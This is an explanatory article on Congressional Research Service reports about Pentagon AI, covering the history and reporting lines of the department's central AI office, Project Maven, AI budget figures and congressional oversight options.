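# Congressional Research Service reports on Pentagon AI organizations and strategy

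## What the Congressional Research Service does and what it has published on Pentagon AI

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the nonpartisan research staff of the United States Congress. Since 2018 it has published reports and short briefs on how the Department of Defense (DOD) organizes, funds and limits its use of artificial intelligence (AI). (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, but CRS still writes DOD.) The subjects include the Pentagon's central AI office, the AI budget, the rules for autonomous weapons, Project Maven, which began by finding objects in drone video, and the department's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic. CRS writes for legislators, but anyone can read its work, and the defense and technology press reports on it.

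The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress. Congress founded it in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service, then renamed it and expanded its duties in 1970, according to CRS's own history. By law it works only for Congress. Its analysts help committees and members of both parties before a bill is drafted, during hearings and floor debate, and in overseeing laws already in force. Besides their published work, analysts brief members, testify at hearings and write confidential memoranda for individual offices.

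### Formats, versions and public access

A CRS Report, with a number that begins with R, can run from several pages to more than a hundred. An In Focus (IF) is a two-page brief, and an Insight (IN) is a short note on a narrow or fast-moving issue. CRS analysts initiate most reports without a request from Congress, according to *What is a CRS report?*, an explainer on the independent archive EveryCRSReport.

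A Congressional Research Service product keeps its number when its text changes. The agency's *About Site & FAQs* says that "New" marks a first publication, "Updated" marks any revision and comes with a new version number, and "Archived" marks a product that analysts have stopped revising. An update can be a rewrite or a corrected typo. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) first appeared on March 13 as IN12669. By April 21 it had reached version 3, which covers two court rulings that came after the first version. A citation of IN12669 without a date could therefore refer to any of the three versions.

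For most of CRS's history, the public had no official way to read its reports. Congressional staff used an internal website, copies went out on request, and outside groups collected what they could. The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2018, signed on March 23 of that year, lifted the legal bar on CRS releasing its products to the public and ordered the Library of Congress to build a website for them. CRS promised in *Public Release of CRS Reports*, a notice to congressional staff, that the public text would match the one Congress sees, except for the authors' phone numbers and email addresses, and that confidential memoranda would stay confidential.

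The Librarian of Congress announced the site that September in the Library of Congress' *Trending* (2018). The site initially offered only Reports, then added In Focus briefs and Insights in March 2019, according to the Library's *New CRS Content Now Online* (2019). The collection moved to Congress.gov in March 2025 and held more than 13,500 products when the Library published *The 2025 Congress.gov Top 25 and Year in Review* (2026).

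CRS published its first long report on military AI on April 26, 2018, just before these events. Readers outside Congress learned of it from notices such as *Pentagon Pursues Artificial Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2018), which the Federation of American Scientists published five days later.

### How CRS differs from an auditor

CRS does not audit the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, and DOD's own Inspector General do that work, and both investigate and recommend fixes.

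In June 2020 the Inspector General found that each military service defined AI differently, and that people within a single service sometimes disagreed on the definition. The auditors recommended that DOD create a process to account accurately for its AI projects. Kelley Sayler, the analyst who has handled much of this subject for the Congressional Research Service, reported the finding and the recommendation in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) but added no further recommendation.

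GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, recommends that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) define who does what in the forum that settles questions of responsible AI use, and address a shortage of staff for that work. It also recommends that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations. CDAO officials told GAO that DOD components had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

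CRS's published work on Pentagon AI relies largely on public documents, testimony and press reports, and its wording carefully reflects that. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a CRS brief on AI and the size of the armed forces, states that CRS "has not identified any DOD statements" of an intention to cut total military strength because of AI. This statement covers only what CRS has found, so it doesn't establish what the department intends.

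### The armed services committees and the question of influence

CRS serves every member of Congress, but its defense products are most relevant to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Each year these committees draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. The act authorizes programs, creates offices, requires reports and prohibits certain activities, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since the early 1960s, so it is the obvious place for a member's proposal on military AI, which might never reach a vote as a separate bill.

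The Congressional Research Service (CRS) sets out choices before a bill and explains what passed afterwards. Its *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers the fiscal year 2026 law section by section, including a group of provisions on AI.

CRS's effect on the bill is hard to establish. CRS makes no recommendations, so its influence can't be measured as GAO's can, by counting how many an agency has carried out. CRS also promises members that it will hold their questions "in the strictest confidence", and its staff may not discuss work for one office with another. As a result, the advice most likely to shape a clause, given in a memorandum or phone call while congressional staff are drafting, leaves no public record.

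The published record can also mislead about how much a CRS report influenced Congress. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* raises the question of how Congress might reform defense acquisition (the way DOD buys things) to help military AI along. Congress later used the FY2021 NDAA to give the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, the authority to do its own buying. The report may not have prompted that change. For its claim that acquisition reform may be necessary, it cites the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who had already made the argument to a House Armed Services subcommittee in January 2018, months before the report existed.

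### The main products on Pentagon AI

Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow at CRS, and Nathan Lucas wrote the original *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and Sayler later took over the updates. It remains the longest CRS treatment of the subject, covering definitions, military uses, obstacles to adoption, Chinese and Russian programs, and the likely effect on combat. A second Report, *Emerging Military Technologies*, covers AI alongside autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, directed energy, biotechnology and quantum technology. Its latest version is Sayler (2024). *Defense Primer* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) summarizes the same six technologies in an In Focus. CRS updated that primer again on January 6, 2026, according to *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won*, an article on the defense news site Army Recognition.

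The newer Congressional Research Service (CRS) products are short and follow events. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) covers a change in whom the CDAO reports to. CRS also published an Insight on the Anthropic dispute, and *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) examines how that dispute may affect competition and innovation. CRS returned to that question on July 31, 2026, in a product that the trade outlet MeriTalk summarized.

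| Number | Product | Dated versions |
|---|---|---|
| R45178 | *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* | First April 26, 2018; updated November 21, 2019; latest November 10, 2020 |
| IF11105 | *Defense Primer: Emerging Technologies* | First February 12, 2019; version 12 on November 4, 2024; latest January 6, 2026 |
| R46458 | *Emerging Military Technologies* | First July 17, 2020; updated November 1, 2022; latest February 22, 2024 |
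| IN12615 | *Realignment of DOD's CDAO* | Updated December 1, 2025 |
| IN12669 | *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* | First March 13, 2026; version 3 on April 21, 2026 |
| IF13197 | *Cyber and AI Provisions in the FY2026 NDAA* | April 7, 2026 |
| IF13217 | *Federal Government and Anthropic* | May 2026 |
| IF13241 | Brief on AI and the size of the armed forces | June 4, 2026 |

The only long CRS report devoted to military AI predates the large language models that the Pentagon argued about in 2026, yet the 2024 edition of *Emerging Military Technologies* still refers readers to it for more on AI. CRS's later work on chatbots, contracts with AI companies and the reorganized AI office is scattered across two- and three-page notes.

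### Six issues for Congress

The 2020 report opens with six questions for legislators. They have stayed more relevant than the rest of the report, and most of them appear again in later CRS publications.

1. What is the right balance between commercial and government money for AI? Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who had run the JAIC, called funding a barrier to progress, and some experts warned of an "innovation deficit" against rivals. Critics replied that the military should use what companies have already built, and that duplicating it would waste taxpayers' money.
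2. How might Congress steer acquisition reform so that DOD can buy AI more easily? One old obstacle is intellectual property, since companies fear losing their rights when they sell to the Pentagon.
3. What has to change in Congress and in DOD for oversight to work? AI spending had no line of its own in the defense budget, and DOD had no agreed definition of AI with which to measure it. Sayler added a complication: a dedicated line might give "false precision", because AI tends to arrive as a part of some larger system.
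4. How should the country weigh research on AI and autonomous systems against ethical considerations? About 30 countries had called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. Some analysts feared that such a ban would also choke off useful military or commercial technology.
5. Which laws or regulations need to change before the military can integrate AI? Candidates included the rules on government data, which AI developers want for training and which secrecy and privacy rules often lock away. There was also no independent body to set and enforce AI safety standards. Ashton Carter, a former defense secretary, had suggested an "AI czar".
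6. What can Congress do about global competition in AI? The main worry was China, which planned to lead the field by 2030, and the main tool under discussion was federal review of foreign investment in American technology companies.

### How the CRS form works

The discussion of funding is typical of CRS reports. It describes one group of experts who want more money and another who think it unnecessary, without endorsing either view. Recommendations appear only as things that Congress "may consider". Sayler's Insight on the Anthropic dispute makes each option conditional. If Congress decides that more oversight is needed, it may write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law or require more notifications. If it finds certain uses of AI too risky for now, it may withhold funds from them. MeriTalk reported that the July 2026 product even includes the option of taking no action and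 waiting for the courts.

This is useful to a committee whose members disagree, because both sides can start from the same material. But a reader often can't tell how much support each side has. The 2020 report attributes to "some experts in the national security community" the view that government shouldn't repeat commercial research when companies take products 90 percent of the way to military use. Its footnote names one person, the CIA's chief technology officer, who was speaking at a conference in 2017. The report also describes the lack of an independent AI safety body as perhaps the most immediate policy concern among AI analysts. Its source for that is a single conversation between CRS and an official at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both views may well have been common, but these citations don't establish that.

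CRS does not always withhold its own judgment. When DOD moved the CDAO from under the deputy secretary to under one of the department's under secretaries, CRS quoted both a critic and a defender of the change, as the form requires, but it also called the move "an effective demotion" in its own voice. It offered Congress only one precedent, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had reportedly lost influence under the same under secretary until Congress ordered that its director report directly to the secretary. CRS made no recommendation, but its choice of example favors the critic's side.

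### How the products age

An "Updated" label guarantees only that something in the text has changed. The November 2020 report correctly identifies Shanahan as the former director of the JAIC, but the articles it cites for his remark on funding date from December 2017 and January 2018, before the JAIC existed.

News articles also sometimes repeat old CRS figures as current. *Emerging Military Technologies* put the number of active DOD AI projects at more than 685 in February 2024. Two years later, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported that the Pentagon "now oversees" more than 685 AI-related projects, and credited CRS.

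CRS's statements about general AI, meaning systems with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, have become outdated fastest. In 2020 CRS wrote that experts "generally agree that it will be many decades" before such systems arrive. In 2024 Sayler wrote that general AI and superintelligence do not yet exist "and may never", and cited a 2014 book for the range of expert opinion. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat human professionals on 41.3 percent of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. The best agent had managed 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025). Forecasts still differ widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg,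 "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", November 2026). The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations only in 2050, assuming it happens this century. Experts no longer generally agree that general AI is many decades away, and the suggestion that it may never exist has become much harder to defend.

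Judging by Army Recognition's summary, the January 2026 primer still treated general AI as hypothetical, but Congress had already started to plan for it. Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, requires DOD to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or achieve general intelligence. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

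## The central AI office and whom it reports to, 2018 to 2026

The Pentagon's central AI office has had three names and, formally, four different superiors since 2018. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer*, Sayler's Congressional Research Service (CRS) Insight on the office's move in August 2025, covers most of this history. The Pentagon's memos support most of Sayler's account, but the Insight leaves out a 2021 law and a 2024 charter, both of which affect the options CRS gave Congress.

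Reporting lines matter because the deputy secretary runs the department day to day and can settle disputes between the military services and the under secretaries. An AI chief who reports to the deputy can take a dispute directly to the deputy, while one who reports to an under secretary has to persuade that under secretary first.

| From | Office | Superior | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | JAIC | Chief Information Officer | Deputy secretary's memo |
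| January 2021 | JAIC | Deputy Secretary | FY2021 NDAA |
| February 2022 | CDAO | Deputy Secretary | Deputy secretary's memos |
| November 2024 | CDAO | Secretary | The office's charter |
| August 2025 | CDAO | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Deputy secretary's memo |
| November 2026 | Super Intelligence Office | No change announced | Press release |

### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

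A memo of June 27, 2018 set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's networks and computing. The JAIC had to coordinate DOD AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. It also ran National Mission Initiatives, large efforts to apply AI to related, urgent problems that the services shared. Early initiatives covered predictive maintenance (working out when equipment will fail), disaster relief, the health of service members, and business processes, none of which involved combat. In 2020 the JAIC turned to joint warfighting.

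DOD set up the JAIC before Section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA became law, although CRS writes that it did so "pursuant to" that section. President Trump signed the act in August 2018, according to Inside Global Tech (2018), a law firm's blog. Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), another law firm, wrote that month that DOD had issued the JAIC memo earlier in the year. Section 238 required the secretary to name, within a year, one senior official to coordinate work on AI and machine learning and help develop ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations. So the department itself chose where to place the JAIC at first, and Congress gave the work a legal basis afterwards.

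The department published a summary of its 2018 AI strategy in February 2019. The strategy made the JAIC the focal point for carrying it out. Its job was to deliver AI tools for important missions, build a common foundation of data and software for other offices, and help coordinate policy on ethics and safety.

A House Armed Services subcommittee proposed putting the JAIC directly under the deputy secretary of defense and giving it a board of directors, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense*. The final FY2021 NDAA, which became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode a veto, moved the JAIC from the CIO to the deputy secretary, according to RTInsights' *Many Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Included in the NDAA*. Section 808 of the act let the JAIC do its own buying.

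Sayler's Insight omits the 2021 move. It says that the creation of the JAIC's successor raised the office's reporting line from the CIO to the deputy secretary, and it treats this change as a sign that the department was giving AI a higher priority, but Congress had ordered the change eleven months earlier.

### The merger into the CDAO

On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, effective February 1, 2022. The order is attached to a later memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The CDAO reported to Hicks and through her to the secretary. It absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and the staff of the Chief Data Officer. In February Hicks added the comptroller's analytics office, which ran Advana, a data platform the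 department uses for finances and audits.

The Chief Data Officer could not move completely to the CDAO, because the FY2020 NDAA required that officer to report through the CIO. Hicks therefore made the officer "operationally aligned" to the CDAO, left the legal reporting line in place, and asked the CDAO to draft a bill to change it. The Pentagon used the same phrase in 2026, in a case directly relevant to CRS's advice.

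The CDAO also inherited the JAIC's buying authority, which the Pentagon's acquisition chief had granted in August 2021, eight months after Section 808 became law. Congress later raised the authority's yearly limit from $75 million to $125 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions*.

Hicks divided AI work among the department's senior officials in a companion memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would lead AI policy from basic research up to developmental prototypes. The CDAO would lead it from operational prototypes to everyday use, along with policy on responsible AI. The CIO kept cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks.

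The office met its June 1, 2022 deadline to reach full operation and had hired nearly a dozen senior leaders by then, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*. But Demarest (2022) reported that the merger would not fully align staff and resources until October.

### What the Inspector General found

The department's adoption strategy of November 2, 2023 replaced the 2018 AI strategy. It required the CDAO to write an implementation plan and work out measures of progress with the CDAO Council, which oversees data governance and settles questions about the use of AI.

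That plan was still a draft in June 2024, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The office's charter, which Hicks had wanted by June 1, 2022, was also still a draft. Officials blamed the amount of coordination the charter needed and a shortage of staff to publish policies. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four old offices, and the draft charter and a companion instruction would have absorbed or canceled only six of those documents. The CDAO and the CIO also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

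The CDAO's office replied that it already had implementation guidance and that this guidance didn't need formal approval. It wanted the Inspector General to blame uneven adoption on the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead. The Inspector General had no evidence for that explanation and refused. But the office conceded that the Inspector General had made "a credible claim" that DOD might not be getting the full benefits of AI.

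All of this happened while the CDAO reported directly to the Pentagon's top leadership, an arrangement that critics of the 2025 move wanted to keep. Reporting directly did not get the office a charter on time or settle the argument with the CIO. However, the Inspector General dropped a planned review of the office's purchases and products to concentrate on policy, so the evaluation does not show whether the office was delivering useful tools.

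The Department of Defense's charter, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on November 18, 2024, four days after the evaluation came out. Maher (2024), in *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy*, called it "long-awaited". Under it, the CDAO "reports directly to the Secretary of Defense". It also canceled the 2018 JAIC memo and Hicks's memos of 2021 and 2022.

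CRS was still relying on those canceled memos a year later, when it wrote that the CDAO had reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025. That may well have been true in practice, since Hicks approved the charter herself as deputy secretary. But formally, the 2025 move was a larger demotion than CRS described, because it took the office from the secretary's level to an under secretary's.

### The August 2025 realignment

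On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Insight quotes four reasons from Feinberg's memo:

1. The move would unify AI strategy, development and implementation under one official, so that DOD could deliver AI faster.
2. It would tie research and engineering more closely to use in operations.
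3. It would make clear who looks after the department's main AI platforms, and who pays for them, over the long term.
4. It would simplify management and oversight "while preserving statutory responsibilities".

This reasoning responds to a real problem. In 2022, Hicks had split responsibility for AI between two officials at the point where a prototype becomes a working tool. Feinberg put both halves under the same person.

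CRS nevertheless called the move "an effective demotion" and quoted Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, on what happens when an office loses its direct line to the secretary or deputy: "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." He meant that people in the services judge an office by whom its head reports to, whatever the leadership intended. Shanahan had direct experience of a lower position, because the JAIC was still part of the CIO's office when he testified at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019).

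The department rejected this view. In a statement on August 20, the CDAO (2025) wrote that the move would speed up AI adoption across the department. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the move "will not create additional review layers or bureaucratic processes" and called it "the next step in making a uniform, AI-first push". CRS also quotes the "next step" line but credits it to "proponents of the move", so a reader of the Insight could easily mistake the Pentagon's defense of its own decision for independent support.

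The effect of the move is hard to isolate because senior leaders and technical staff had already been leaving the office since the start of the second Trump administration, as MeriTalk reported that August. If the CDAO became weaker after the move, those departures could explain it as well as the lower rank could.

### The Defense Innovation Unit comparison

CRS said Congress could direct GAO to study how DOD manages AI, including how different reporting structures affect DOD's ability to field AI safely and quickly, or could prescribe a reporting structure itself.

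The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, was the model for a reporting structure set by law. It had once reported to the same under secretary. Section 913 of the FY2024 NDAA made its director report to the secretary of defense "without intervening authority".

Comparing the CDAO with the DIU is reasonable because both offices ended up under the same official, but their jobs differ. The DIU can succeed one project at a time by finding a company and getting its product to a military customer. The CDAO also writes data and AI policy for the whole department and has to get the services and commands to follow it. Rank probably matters more for that work, so if anything the DIU example understates the case for a direct reporting line.

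More importantly, Section 913 did not keep the DIU out of the under secretary's control. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth put Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, in charge of the department's whole innovation system. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* lists the DIU and the CDAO among the organizations that would be "operationally aligned" under Michael. Hicks had used the same phrase for the Chief Data Officer in 2021, and it again seems to mean that someone else directs the office while its legal reporting line stays the same. An August 2025 news article that CRS cited about the DIU had reported Michael's assurance that the unit would remain independent.

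CRS could not have known about the overhaul when it updated the Insight in December 2025, but the DIU's experience now suggests that a mandated reporting line gives an office only limited protection. A law to protect the CDAO would probably have to settle who directs its work and controls its budget, as well as whom its chief reports to.

Shanahan was less critical of the overhaul than he had been of the August move. He told Breaking Defense that he liked "the alignment rationale", but he predicted friction because the lines between the chief technology officer, the DIU and the CDAO had blurred. Mike Groen, who succeeded Shanahan at the JAIC, agreed and wished that the Pentagon would write less about organization and write more code.

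CRS also had a closer precedent than the DIU. Congress had already set the reporting line of this same office in the FY2021 NDAA, by amending Section 238. When Hicks gave the CDAO a direct line to the deputy secretary in December 2021, she cited Section 238 "as amended". The Insight doesn't address whether that requirement still applied in August 2025. If it did, Feinberg could not properly override it with a memo, and Congress would need compliance with the old mandate more than a new one. If later amendments had removed it, Congress had itself given up the protection that CRS suggested it might now create. Feinberg's promise to preserve "statutory responsibilities" doesn't settle the question, because an office can keep all its duties and still report to someone else.

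### Testimony and a new name

In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, then the CDAO, described his office's work to a House Armed Services subcommittee without mentioning whom he reported to (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He wrote that the office's main platforms had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He also reported that the office could award some contracts in as little as 45 days, a process that had once taken years, and that GenAI.mil, the department's site for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users. The office had launched seven projects under the department's January 2026 AI strategy.

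The Pentagon is clearly not ignoring an office with that much wartime work, which counts against Shanahan's prediction. Still, Stanley was describing his own office, and he compared its fastest new contracts with its slow old ones. Much of the wartime work also grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, so the realignment may have contributed little to it.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. The change follows the White House's September 29 executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The order gives the new term the same meaning AI already has in federal law, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The new name therefore doesn't mean the office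 now works only on systems more capable than people.

The department's announcement, reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), covers a logo, a web address and social media accounts, and promises that existing programs and partnerships will continue. It mentions no change in reporting lines. The office presumably still reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, but the Pentagon has made this harder to check. Later that month, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons did not describe the office's current organization to Vincent, and would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the office's best-known program.

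### Whether Congress acted on the options

Congress does not appear to have adopted either of CRS's options. The FY2026 NDAA became law less than three weeks after CRS updated the Insight, which left little time for the advice to affect it. Section 1535 of the act did give the deputy secretary a new role in AI, leading the AI Futures Steering Committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. LawAI lists the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering among the officials who may sit on the committee. A seat would give the CDAO regular contact with the deputy secretary but wouldn't change whom the CDAO reports to.

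GAO published a report on Pentagon AI in October 2026, but its recommendations concern responsible AI and staffing, not the comparison of reporting structures that CRS had suggested.

Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a House amendment to the next defense bill proposed in June 2026, comes closest to CRS's other option. It would rewrite Section 238 to name the CDAO as the leader of the department's AI coordination. This would make it harder for the department to give the job to someone else, but would not by itself restore a direct reporting line to the deputy secretary. Five months after the proposal, the department dropped the CDAO name from the office.

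## Project Maven and the Pentagon's AI budget

Project Maven began in April 2017 as a team under the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Its software used computer vision, a kind of AI that recognizes objects in images, to search drone video for hostile activity that the military might target. Analysts had been spending hours doing this by eye. The team's first assignment was the campaign against the Islamic State. By April 2018, when CRS published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, the team had installed its tools at 10 sites and planned to reach 30 by the middle of the year.

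The Congressional Research Service (CRS) repeatedly uses Maven as an example in its longer work, but does not appear to have published anything on Maven alone. The 2020 edition uses it to illustrate AI in combat, fast purchasing, resistance inside the military, and some companies' refusal to work with DOD.

### Maven in the CRS reports

The 2020 edition opens with the claim that Maven has used AI to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria, but the article it cites dates from May 2017, when the team had only just received that mission. Later in the report, CRS provides better support by citing a December 2017 article to state that the team was by then fielding a commercial prototype in combat. This shows that the military used the software in war, but gives legislators little basis for judging how well it worked.

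Maven had a prototype in combat eight months after its office was created. An internal DOD study, also cited by CRS, found that a typical program takes 91 months to get from its first analysis of options to an initial working capability. The comparison somewhat overstates Maven's speed advantage, because a prototype is an earlier stage than a working capability. Critics said DOD would have to repeat Maven's success across many programs before it could say it had solved its buying problem. Members of the Maven team also reported resistance from the military, because the software disrupted people's work and didn't always bring an immediately visible benefit.

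Google is CRS's main example of a company unwilling to work with the Pentagon. In May 2018, CRS writes, Google employees successfully lobbied the company to withdraw from Maven and "refrain from further collaboration with DOD". The headline of the *New York Times* article that CRS cites makes the narrower claim that Google would not renew a Pentagon contract. CRS balances the example with Amazon's Jeff Bezos, who said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

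Google's case is the best known, but it may not be typical, since ethical objections are only one reason companies avoid working with DOD. The same CRS report cites a 2017 GAO study of 12 companies that had chosen not to do business with the department, and all 12 gave the complexity of defense purchasing as a reason.

### Two programs named Maven

Maven has since become two programs. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, took over the original work of finding objects in images and video. NGA's Maven became a program of record in 2023, meaning it has formal approval and its own planned funding over several years. The other program, the Maven Smart System, is Palantir software that grew out of the same project and helps commanders combine information and make decisions. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon set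 out to make the Smart System a program of record as well, which Tom's Hardware described as formalizing it as a core military system.

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $2.3 billion for two programs, the Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, without giving an amount for each. It places both under Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. Its list of AI spending has no separate amount for NGA's Maven.

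A 2020 CRS report covered Project Maven under intelligence, and Joint All-Domain Command and Control under command and control. Readers need both sections for the background to the Maven Smart System.

### Why AI spending is hard to measure

Congress tracks defense research money through program elements, the basic lines of the research budget, but CRS found no program element for AI. In the defense policy act for fiscal year 2018, CRS traced Army AI money to the lines for Computer and Software Technology, Advanced Computer Science, and Ground Robotics. Other AI money was included in the budget for larger systems.

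In 2018 CRS suggested that Congress might create a separate program element to make AI funding easier to see. In the 2020 edition, CRS still called the lack of a separate line an impediment, but it also warned of "false precision". For example, if the Army bought a self-driving vehicle, someone would have to decide whether the AI line should include only the steering software, the sensors and computer it needs, or the whole vehicle. The budget would show an exact total for AI, but that total would depend on many such decisions.

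A shared definition of AI would help, but DOD was slow to adopt one. The FY2019 NDAA required the secretary of defense to define AI by August 13, 2019. In November 2020 CRS reported that no official US government definition existed, and Sayler wrote the same in 2024. The act defined AI for its own purposes, but very broadly. One of the definition's five parts covers any artificial system "designed to act rationally", which could include a lot of ordinary software.

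The Inspector General found in 2020 that the services defined AI differently and so reported different kinds of projects to the JAIC. As a result, the JAIC was not overseeing the same kinds of work in each service. According to GAO, DOD has since settled on a description of AI as machines doing tasks that normally require human intelligence. A budget officer still couldn't use that description to determine how much of the self-driving vehicle to count as AI spending.

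### Four totals that measure different things

CRS products give four totals for the Pentagon's AI spending:

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Just over $600 million | AI contracts, as counted by the analytics company Govini | Spending |
| 2021 | $2.5 billion | Unclassified AI and autonomy | Request |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | Unclassified AI | Request |
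| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI and CJADC2, including $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure | Request |

The 2020 edition states that DOD's AI investments grew from the starting figure to the FY2021 figure. In 2024 Sayler wrote that they had grown from the same starting figure to the FY2024 figure, and explained in a footnote that the FY2024 figure was a request and that actual spending might be higher. The starting figure came from Govini, which the 2020 edition cites in a footnote but the 2024 report does not. The FY2021 figure includes autonomy, so the drop of more than a quarter between the FY2021 and FY2024 figures is not evidence of a cut in AI spending.

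The FY2027 request of $58.5 billion is about 32 times the FY2024 request. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service cited the amount as "AI-related investments" and did not break it down. One chapter of the Department of War's overview calls the money an investment in AI, while another calls it an investment in AI and CJADC2.

Of the $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion is for what the department calls an AI Arsenal, which consists of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers, with commercial capacity for periods of high demand. The department describes this as a multi-year investment, so it is not directly comparable with the FY2024 request for AI, which covered a single year.

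Without the Arsenal, $12.5 billion remains, about seven times the FY2024 request. This includes $6.8 billion to build AI into military systems and office work, $2.2 billion for research and development, and the $2.3 billion for the Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. The overview doesn't itemize the other $1.2 billion or so.

The FY2021 figure counted AI and autonomy together. The FY2027 overview lists autonomous and remotely operated systems separately, at $54.0 billion. Adding that to the AI request gives more than $110 billion, about 45 times the FY2021 figure, although some money may appear in both amounts. Pentagon spending on AI has almost certainly grown a great deal since 2016, but each of these ratios compares totals that cover different things.

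### The drone request and mandatory money

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaces Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drone initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group received $225.9 million in FY2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it in FY2027.

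The DAWG's funding is separate from the $58.5 billion AI request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for the DAWG, under the name Drone Dominance, and $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure on another line. Together, these amounts exceed $58.5 billion, so the AI request could not include both.

They share a dependence on mandatory money, which comes from laws other than the annual appropriations acts that provide discretionary money. For FY2027, the Pentagon wants Congress to provide the mandatory part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority.

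| FY2027 request | Total | Mandatory | Mandatory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of DOD | $1,450 billion | $350 billion | 24% |
| AI and CJADC2 | $58.5 billion | At least $46.0 billion | At least 79% |
| DAWG | $54.6 billion | $53.6 billion | 98% |

The mandatory budget also includes $2.4 billion for a classified effort called AI-Enabled Deterrence and $500 million for projects under the department's new AI strategy. If the $58.5 billion AI request includes both, its mandatory share rises to about 84 percent.

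The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains how funding defense through reconciliation affects congressional control. In reconciliation, the armed services committees write the defense provisions instead of the appropriations committees, which normally decide how much each program gets. Regular appropriations acts also come with explanations that connect the money to individual budget lines, but the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided about $152 billion for defense, came with none. It funded broad purposes and particular weapons, and DOD then reported how it planned to allocate the money.

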